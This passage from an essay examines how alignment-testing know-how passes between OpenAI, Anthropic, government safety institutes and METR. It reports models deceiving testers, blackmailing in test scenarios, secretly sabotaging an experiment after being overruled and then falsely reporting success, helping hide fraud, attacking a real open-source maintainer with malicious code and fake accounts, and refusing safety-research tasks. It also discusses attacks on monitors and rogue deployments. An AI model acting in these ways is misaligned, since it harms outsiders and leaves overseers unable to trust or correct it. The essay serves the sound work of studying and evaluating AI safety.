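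Such mistakes affected every model, but they affected the Claude models more. The grader typically went wrong when a model declined or redirected a request in a nuanced way instead of flatly refusing. OpenAI concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker after allowing for the errors.

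The way OpenAI calculated the score probably made the grader's mistakes matter more. Its main measure counts only the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts. This is sensible, since an attacker needs only one success, but answers the grader wrongly marks as harmful tend to land in that tenth. In a simplified example, the grader marks each of 1,200 answers as good or bad, and the score is the share of good answers among the worst 120. A model that truly fails 40 times has 80 good answers in that group, for a score of 0.67. If the grader also marks 40 good answers as bad, the score halves to 0.33, even though only about 3% of the grades are wrong.

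Almost anyone would see the mistake in the landlord answer once it was in front of them. Deciding to read the transcripts at all was harder, because the score looked plausible and put OpenAI's own models ahead. The OpenAI team evidently had this habit already and did not need to learn it from Anthropic. They describe close reading as an established best practice for researchers.

All of OpenAI's examples are acceptable answers that the grader marked as failures. A grader can also pass a harmful answer, but finding those errors means reading the answers marked safe, which are far more numerous and which nobody has a particular reason to doubt. OpenAI does not report doing this, so its reading may have missed such errors. This fits the earlier worry about misbehaviour tests, that errors that make a model look good are the most likely to go unnoticed.

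Other scores also needed interpretation. The Claude models resisted some jailbreaks written in less common languages, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff thought the models had not understood the question. A later model with better language skills might comply. In one instruction test, the system message required the model to speak only in poems, and then a simulated user described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. They failed the test under its rules, but OpenAI rightly treated this as good alignment.

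Reasoning traces were the hardest to interpret. When o3 was about to lie, it usually wrote that in its reasoning. Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with deception even when it went on to deceive. In one scenario, it had got around a limit on computing resources, and when challenged it planned an explanation that would avoid "direct admission". OpenAI's readers found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's. The reason may be how Opus 4 reasons, or it may partly be that they had spent far more time reading o3. Someone from Anthropic working beside them could have helped them tell which, but neither company describes such a session.

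### Tests made for somebody else's model

OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons between the models, partly because its staff knew their own models much better than Anthropic's. This matters because people make hard tests by trying things on a model and keeping what works, so the finished test is adapted to that model's weaknesses.

OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicts between system and user messages by reusing attacks on its own models. Human red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) had saved the user's side of conversations that worked against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those messages to Claude word for word. A live attacker would have adapted to Claude's replies, but the fixed scripts could not. OpenAI said that Claude's strong result was to be expected for this reason, although it matched other evidence that Claude was good at such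 tasks.

The table lists the features most likely to have biased the comparison. The last column is a judgement about the direction of each effect, and nobody has measured the sizes.

| Test | Feature of the design | Who it probably favoured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, conflicting instructions | Red-teamers found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, SimpleQA | The authors chose questions that ChatGPT found difficult | Anthropic |
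| OpenAI, scheming | Testers developed most scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, maths tutor | Testers left out the developer message, an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, StrongREJECT | The grader misread indirect refusals | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, most tests | The harness passed everything as text, against OpenAI's advice for its API | Anthropic |
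| Anthropic, most tests | Claude models summarised and scored the transcripts | Unclear, possibly Anthropic |

The developer message raised scores in the tutor test substantially, to above 0.98 for o3 and above 0.75 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI left it out so that both companies' models would face the same conditions, but this meant testing its own models without a protection that a real customer could use. Neither including nor omitting the message is neutral, and a tester has to know both products well to see the drawbacks of each choice.

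Anthropic had similar trouble testing OpenAI's models. Most of its tests used a harness that handled the model's tools and instructions as plain text, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also relied on writing the opening words of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. OpenAI's engineers could presumably have helped with both problems quickly. But Anthropic clearly knew about them, so it probably lacked time or access more than knowledge.

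The prompts were files that could be copied exactly, but copying them did not pass on the red-teamers' skill at finding new ones, known as elicitation. A fair test would have needed people to attack Claude with as much effort and skill as they had applied to OpenAI's models. Exchanging API access lets testers practise elicitation on a new model, but it doesn't give them anyone to learn it from.

### What each company learned

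OpenAI said Anthropic's tests supported OpenAI's own finding that reasoning models tended to do best. The tests also pointed to weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, in areas such as misuse and sycophancy. Some of Anthropic's scenarios tested behavior that OpenAI's did not, under headings such as "Spirituality & Gratitude", "Bizarre Behavior" and whistleblowing. OpenAI valued these as a check that its models behaved well outside the areas it tested most.

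Most of this is confirmation. OpenAI also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it launched that model in early August, at most a few weeks after the testing. Most of the work on those improvements must have been under way before Anthropic's results arrived, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI learned how to fix anything from the exercise.

The new scenarios are a better candidate for know-how that the exercise passed on. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as arguing that such scenarios can be designed in too many ways for one research team to explore them all. If OpenAI's staff had never thought to test how a model behaves in long spiritual conversations, they now knew that another team considered it worth doing. That is useful, but Anthropic could also pass it on by publishing a list of scenarios.

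heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes a short account from Anthropic, which says that it learned about its models' limitations from OpenAI's findings and that "our work evaluating OpenAI's models has helped us improve our own tools." The second benefit is more relevant to passing on know-how because Anthropic gained it by doing the testing. OpenAI likewise learned from its testing that its grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of the models most familiar to it.

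So both companies improved, or at least came to understand, their tools by using them on an unfamiliar model from the other company. Learning by practice like this is harder to get from a document, since a team that had only read about Claude's indirect refusals might not have realised that its own grader would misjudge them. But unlike the laser builders, the teams did not need to meet anybody from the other company to learn this.

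OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively search for failures. Anthropic's auditing agents did work in 2025 that sounds similar to adversarial auditing. The resemblance is weak evidence that the joint evaluation passed on know-how, because Anthropic has published its methods and released Petri to everyone, and searching for failures is an obvious thing to try.

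### How much does "straightforward" prove?

OpenAI reported that the evaluations were "overall straightforward to run", which counts against the idea that testing a new model requires knowledge only its builders have. If alignment testing depended heavily on hidden skill, a first attempt on a rival's model would probably have involved many false starts, as the Glasgow team's first weeks with the sapphire did.

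The exercise is weaker evidence that know-how was passed on than it may seem, because each team ran its own tests with tools it already knew, and only the model was new. Neither team had to make the other's tests work. If OpenAI had handed over its scheming scenarios and a team at Anthropic had tried to reproduce the published rates without help, the result would have been some evidence of whether files alone can pass on the skill. The laser laboratories faced a similar task.

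The remark is also about running the tests, whereas most of the difficulties OpenAI describes came afterwards. OpenAI discovered that a ranking was wrong only after extensive manual inspection, and it called building fully reliable graders "a fundamentally hard problem". A new team could well run the tests smoothly from the start and still accept a grader's wrong results.

The two companies that found the exercise easy, OpenAI and Anthropic, had two of the most experienced alignment teams in the world, and so a great deal of absorptive capacity. For next time, OpenAI recommended more shared scaffolding (general-purpose code for running tests) and more standardisation, an area where it thought independent evaluators such as UK AISI and CAISI were especially valuable. This suggests that much of the remaining inconvenience was an engineering problem, which written standards and shared code can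 address.

I read "straightforward" as decent evidence that two expert teams can test each other's models without much instruction. It is weak evidence about anyone less experienced, and almost no evidence about the skill of designing a test or knowing when to disbelieve its results.

### Testing a rival without asking

A developer can test a competitor's public model without an agreement, so comparing the exercise with such tests gives a rough idea of what cooperation added.

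Anthropic had published such a study in June 2025, the month the mutual testing began. It gave models from several companies the test in which Claude had blackmailed a fictional engineer. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic also found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, and it released its methods so that others could repeat the study. The mutual evaluation then reported that all the models it covered would sometimes attempt blackmail, which the June study had already found for at least Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

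*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a more ambitious follow-up a year later, tested 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The researchers came from Anthropic, UK AISI, the start-up Theorem and the training programme MATS. None came from the other companies whose models they tested. They devised situations in which a failure would do harm, wrote them as simulated workplaces, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts by hand. When they found a striking failure, they repeated the scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to sort the results.

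In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company, on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In the run described most fully, it replaced the file that controlled the removal with one full of zeros, so the training appeared to work but changed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked very specific questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so once.

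In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was the assistant to a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. It sent investors a misleading figure and, at his request, removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a different run of the same scenario, it recognised the fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to take no further action. OpenAI can read both transcripts in full, because all of the transcripts are public.

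This work has the same weakness as the 2025 exercise. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario by trying it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version in which it would misbehave. Twenty runs is also a small sample: by their statistical method, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. With the 100 runs per scenario that OpenAI used in 2025, the limit would be about 4%.

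Tests without permission can also be very large. Another study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, done with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose between competing principles. The researchers used the large differences between the models' responses to find contradictions in the written specification they were examining.

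Compared with these studies, the 2025 agreement added less than one might expect. Its clearest contribution was relaxing safeguards. This matters most for requests about weapons or drugs, which an external filter might otherwise block, and those requests produced Anthropic's most serious findings about OpenAI's models. It probably matters much less for blackmail or sabotage in a fictional office, where the June 2025 study had found high rates without any exchange between the companies.

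Cooperation also made the testing reciprocal. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude, published the results, and responded publicly to Anthropic's findings. A company that tests a rival's models without cooperation gets no tests of its own models in return, and the rival is free to ignore the findings. But the agreement covered only two developers, while the studies done without an agreement covered at least four each.

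OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers for their collaboration, so the testers had some conversation, and it may have been more useful than either company reported. But the published results still contained the kinds of problem that a short talk would settle, such as how best to connect a harness to OpenAI's API. This suggests that contact around the tests was limited, although a tight schedule could also explain these problems.

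Neither company described its training methods in enough detail for the other to copy them. OpenAI credited some of GPT-5's improvement to a method called Safe Completions, and it learned from Anthropic's findings on misuse where its older models were weak. The most valuable know-how for a developer trying to improve its models would have been how Anthropic made Claude more cautious and how OpenAI made o3 better aligned than Opus 4, but the exchange covered neither.

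### No second exchange so far

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and hoped it would serve as an example for the whole industry. At the start of August 2025, before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, citing a breach of its terms of service.

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a second mutual evaluation, though they came close to arranging one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported this in September 2026, and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that the deal lapsed after reaching the contracts stage. The two companies were also in talks with Google that month about regulating themselves jointly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

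A single round is a poor basis for trading know-how between competitors, for the reasons von Hippel gives. Repeating the tests would also have made any transfer easier to see. If OpenAI had tested Claude again a year later with a grader that could recognise an indirect refusal, there would be at least one documented case of a skill that lasted.

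## Government institutes that test models before release

Government institutes have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models repeatedly since 2024, while the two companies have published one round of tests on each other's models. Repetition matters because the steel mills traded know-how mainly when they expected to deal with each other again. Institutes also don't compete with developers, so developers risk less by being open with them. If contact passes on alignment know-how at all, it should do so between institutes and developers.

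### How an institute gets a model

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a unit of NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

Under a testing agreement, the developer typically gives the institute a version of the model before release, often with some safeguards switched off. The institute runs its tests and reports privately to the developer, which decides what to fix. Either side may later publish a summary, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

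The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and model access, and let experts move between them, according to UK AISI. They published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests on the same model, in fields such as biology, cyberattacks and software development. In both reports, the institutes warned that their testers had limited time and resources. Developers also keep adjusting a model until they release it, so a test of an early version can miss a fault that appears later or find one that the developer then removes.

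By late 2026 the main agreements were these:

| Institute | Developer | Date | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Research and testing |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | May 2026 | Tests before and after release, security research |
| UK AISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Continuing | Tests of abilities, safeguards and alignment |
| UK AISI | Google DeepMind | Expanded December 2025 | Research |
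| UK AISI | Microsoft | May 2026 | High-risk abilities, safeguards, effects on society |

MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older deals to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes the agency's aims, which are to assess what frontier models can do and to improve AI security. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* adds that the research concerns the models' implications for national security. Alignment is not prominent in these accounts, and most of the public evidence about it comes from the British institute.

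UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The earlier Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI could test it, so Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asks why the new version was different.

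On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

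After missing a round of testing before release, the institute could still learn about the models, but it had lost the chance to influence them before they reached the public. Later in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported UK AISI's tests of several models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The testers had access to the models' full reasoning and had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, which ordinary customers cannot do.

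### What developers show the testers

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These are the most detailed public accounts of what institutes receive. The work aimed to stop people from misusing models, so only some of it applies to alignment.

Anthropic gave the institutes several configurations of its system, ranging from a model with no protection to one with full safeguards. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, and let them watch the scores its filters assigned during an attack. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model that would not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse.

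A list of known weaknesses is what Collins calls relational knowledge. The live scores are more interesting because they give testers fast feedback, which people usually need to acquire a practical skill. A tester who sees the scores learns how close each attempt came to succeeding and can adjust the next one, while an outsider attacking a finished product learns only that an attempt failed.

Anthropic thought the testers had become more skilled by working alongside it, a claim few developers have made so directly. It reported that sustained work let the outside teams build expertise in the system and find more complex flaws than a single evaluation would have, and that the two sides were in daily contact during critical phases. No second team had the documents without the daily contact, so nobody can say how much the conversations contributed.

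Developers have also given the institute reasoning traces. Järviniemi and colleagues had full traces from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which they describe as crucial to understanding the July 2026 incident. Neither developer normally sees the other's traces. A tester who reads both can learn how each company's models tend to express a plan to deceive. OpenAI's staff had trouble with this when they read Claude Opus 4's reasoning in 2025.

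UK AISI also uses its own version of Petri, a tool from Anthropic. Kai Fronsdal, the first author of Anthropic's paper on Petri, co-wrote the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so someone who had helped build the tool helped the institute apply it. Petri is public, though, and other teams use it without such help. The institute has also hired experienced people, who by early 2024 included leaders from DeepMind.

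The main gap in these institutes' knowledge is how models are trained. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that the way Anthropic trained Mythos 5 had caused its behaviour, but they lacked the training information and experimental data to explain it with confidence. An institute that never sees how a developer produces good behaviour can become expert at finding faults without learning how to remove them.

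### What developers get back

In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards around ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. One of the institutes' findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that weakness alone would not have been enough.

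Most of these repairs required no new skill at OpenAI or Anthropic. Engineers who receive a clear report of a flaw can usually fix it with what they already know, as Anthropic did when an outside partner told it about the sandbox incident. The restructuring more likely involved new know-how, because Anthropic's staff had to understand why the attack had worked to decide that a whole design was at fault. That understanding should help them with attacks nobody has tried yet.

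Later results do not settle whether the testing made developers' safeguards stronger. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems. The safeguards were still not secure after these rounds of testing, but the institute had also become better at attacking them over the same months. Separating the effects of these changes would require running the attacks of early 2025 and those of 2026 against both old and new safeguards.

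The institute has since applied the same approach to work closer to alignment. In July 2026 its Control Red Team published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use, which are meant to detect misbehaviour by the companies' own AI agents. Knowing how to get past a monitor is useful to the people who run it, because they otherwise learn only about the misbehaviour it catches.

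### Testing for alignment

Testers measure a model's ability by trying to make it succeed. In an alignment test, they try to find out whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which UK AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem". In November 2025 the institute reported alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, which it ran in simulated scenarios as part of its work with Anthropic.

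Souly, Kirk and colleagues later described the institute's methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) and applied them to four models. They tested, among other things, whether the models would sabotage research on AI safety. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part. Refusals limit what the test can show, because a model that declines a task never reaches the point where it could sabotage it. They also matter to companies that plan to have their models do safety research, since the models may refuse the work.

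In July, the institute unexpectedly made its most important finding about alignment while testing something else.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute was running a routine cyber evaluation in which models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. Some of the models had targeted real people and organisations instead of the simulated network.

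Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst, submitting malicious code to a real open-source project and then creating several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Across 122 runs with several models, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

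The institute had made mistakes of its own. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. It also had not explicitly told the models to leave outsiders alone. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute said that until then it had not been sure whether models with alignment training needed to be told this.

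This was a gap in practical knowledge, but a visit to Anthropic probably would not have filled it. Anthropic had found three similar incidents of its own, which it disclosed on 30 July, and a fourth in August. In those cases, Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built, after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic had apparently also expected better behaviour from its models. Its pre-release assessment had rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

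### Two analyses of one event

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and that a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. The two organisations also discussed their findings as they worked. METR was to review the incident separately.

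The table compares what was available to each side. The entries on internal activity and on OpenAI's models are inferred from the access developers usually allow.

| Evidence | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | Yes, for a few researchers | Yes, for a few researchers |
| Mythos 5's full reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| The set-up of the original test | First-hand | Through the institute |
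| How Anthropic trained Mythos 5 | No | Yes |
| Activity inside the model's network | Probably not | Yes |
| Full reasoning of OpenAI's models | Yes | Probably not |

Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake, as it had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute was still unsure how far the model had believed they were characters.

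During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. For their experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With each edited summary, they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection and separately asked it about the maintainer.

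With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. It continued in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

They also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was not real, and listed 15 kinds that did not hold up. For example, Mythos 5 argued that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning".

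This experiment required a good deal of judgment beyond scoring. Someone who only counted how often Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated might have blamed the incident on a confusing test environment. The researchers distinguished what the model said from what it did, and checked whether its errors tended in one direction.

To test whether the event was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faces a cybersecurity challenge and could attack outsiders to solve it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had considered roughly comparable, did so in 8%, although it often ran out of space for its reasoning and might have gone further with more space. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 did it once in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

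The replay of the original incident gave less reassuring results than those last figures. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said that it would harm real people. The replay differed from the 100 scenarios in several ways, including that it started with an attack already under way and counted preparing an attack as well as delivering one. But a developer that had run only the 100 scenarios could easily have concluded that Mythos 5.1 no longer had the problem.

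### Where the institute and Anthropic agree

Anthropic and the institute agreed on the main facts. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because they had shared their findings. The institute's researchers also cite Anthropic's analysis of its own four incidents, published on 9 September, which reached a similar conclusion about biased reasoning.

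They disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum gives improved training and awareness of being tested as the two possible explanations. The institute would not confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models recognised alignment tests much more often. Mythos 5 had mentioned possible testing in only 2% of its runs.

Anthropic is better placed to resolve this because it can compare versions from different stages of training and study the network's internals, but it has a commercial interest in the more flattering answer. The institute has no such interest but cannot run those experiments. Its researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it complete its task, and they recommend that people with detailed access to training processes investigate. After three months of close cooperation, only Anthropic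 could study the part of the problem that matters most for building a better model.

Both sides learned from the work. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in cyber tests, and it now monitors its evaluations while they run. Anthropic received the results of an outside team's experiments on its model, plus a comparison with OpenAI's models that it could hardly have made itself. A written report could convey nearly all of this. The discussions between the two groups may have passed on more, such as how each decides which explanation to test first, but nobody has published a record of them.

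Preparing evidence for an outsider also made Anthropic check its own work, whether or not the outsider had anything to teach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found its fourth incident, from January 2026, only while assembling transcripts to give to METR. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of them. It then widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

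### Carrying lessons between rivals

An institute that tests several developers' models could use what it learns from one company to help another. In the best documented case, which followed directly from the incident, UK AISI built the test with 100 scenarios around the behaviour it had seen most severely in an Anthropic model. It then ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

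A fault in one company's model led to a check on a rival's within about two months. But OpenAI did not need the institute to alert it, because its own GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions in the same July evaluation, its agents had been involved in a separate hacking incident, and UK AISI had published its first report on 4 August. The institute contributed a finished test and figures for competing models under the same conditions, which OpenAI would have struggled to produce alone.

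The result was still hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. The institute points out that the attacks were outside the task either way, and that Mythos 5 had also claimed its victims were simulated when they were real.

OpenAI learns from the test that a problem exists, but not how to train a model without it. If Anthropic did find a training method that made Mythos 5.1 safer, the institute could not pass it on to OpenAI, because the institute does not have the method. Institutes can share only what developers let them see, and developers show them far more about how models behave than about the training that produced that behavior.

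Confidentiality limits the rest, though less than one might expect. Järviniemi and colleagues published attack rates for named models from rival companies side by side and quoted raw reasoning from Claude models at length. They had the same access to OpenAI's models, but all the excerpts in the body of their report come from Claude, perhaps only because the investigation was about Mythos 5. A reader at OpenAI can now study how a competitor's model reasons its way to an attack, which developers don't usually let each other see.

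Most of what the institute passes on is general advice. Its publications include early lessons from evaluating frontier systems in 2024, principles for testing safeguards in 2025, and a post of October 2026 on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. The lessons from attacking several companies' monitors are also general. Leaving out the particulars protects each company's secrets, but practitioners often need those particulars. For example, "Check whether your monitor accepts a model's excuses" is sound advice, but an engineer would learn more from seeing an excuse that a monitor accepted.

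The events of summer 2026 also give some evidence that lessons were not passed on. Within a few months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all involved in attacks on real systems. The causes varied. UK AISI had given its models internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's partner had done so by accident. But several of the best-informed organisations in the field had trusted similar arrangements, and no institute had warned them in time. Anthropic did not know about its own January incident until August, so it could not have shared the lesson earlier.

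### How institutes learn from each other

Other countries have copied the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten of them, often set up with British help. Many belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run joint tests since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1.

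The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. Institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, as did a team from the European Commission. The participants said they were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores.

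Having several institutes run the same tests on the same models is a better way to reveal hidden know-how than the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Any difference in their results must come from chance or from how the teams worked. The teams can then compare notes to find the setting or habit that the instructions left out, much as a visitor to the Canadian laser laboratory would have noticed where the capacitor hung.

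To show that they had learned from this, the institutes would have to differ less on similar tasks in a later exercise. The network has instead moved from multilingual questions and answers to agents, so the exercises are difficult to compare. The third exercise also didn't test whether models pursue aims of their own, and judgment seems to matter most in such tests.

UK AISI and CAISI have continued to work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Two months later, the White House was asking American developers to withhold their newest models from UK AISI.

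## Outside evaluators working inside companies

After three months of work on the July 2026 incident, UK AISI still lacked the information about training that it needed to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Some developers now share more of this information with outsiders. They answer written questions about how they trained a model, hand over internal data, and sometimes let evaluators work in their offices and talk to staff. METR has published most of the detailed accounts of such work. It has seen confidential information from at least four competing developers, so it is unusually well placed to pass good practice between them.

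### What a model cannot show from outside

A tester with access only to the model can measure its behavior but may not know how far to trust the measurement. Suppose a model's reasoning traces contain no hint of deception. The model may have had no deceptive plans, or the developer may have rewarded it during training for reasoning that looked harmless. Repeating the test would not show which explanation is right, but an engineer who worked on the training could easily settle the question.

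Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak to staff directly. But it also says that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI has used less intrusive arrangements since GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts them into three categories:

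- In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a model, often an early version.
- In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5, they invented their own biology scenarios and scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a less experienced novice.
- In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI runs its own tests and interprets the results.

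Methodology reviews give outsiders the best view of how OpenAI works, since they are judging the company's procedure as well as its model.

### The GPT-5 checklist

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning traces, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion depends on the traces being a reasonably accurate record of what the model is doing, which is hard to establish from outside the company.

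METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR has not published the full list. Lucas Sato of METR said on LessWrong that the public evaluation left out some of the checklist's details and wording, and that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

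METR's later work illustrates what such questions cover. In early 2026, companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. They also gave METR enough information about the models' design to establish that none of their best models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them out.

Answers like these are facts about a model, and an outsider often has to take them on trust. The questions contain more know-how than the answers, because METR had to work out which facts about training would undermine a test. A developer that receives the list learns what an experienced outsider would want to rule out, and can ask its own teams the same questions before the next model.

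### Four developers in one exercise

The next step was to ask several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR describes the process in this order:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces.
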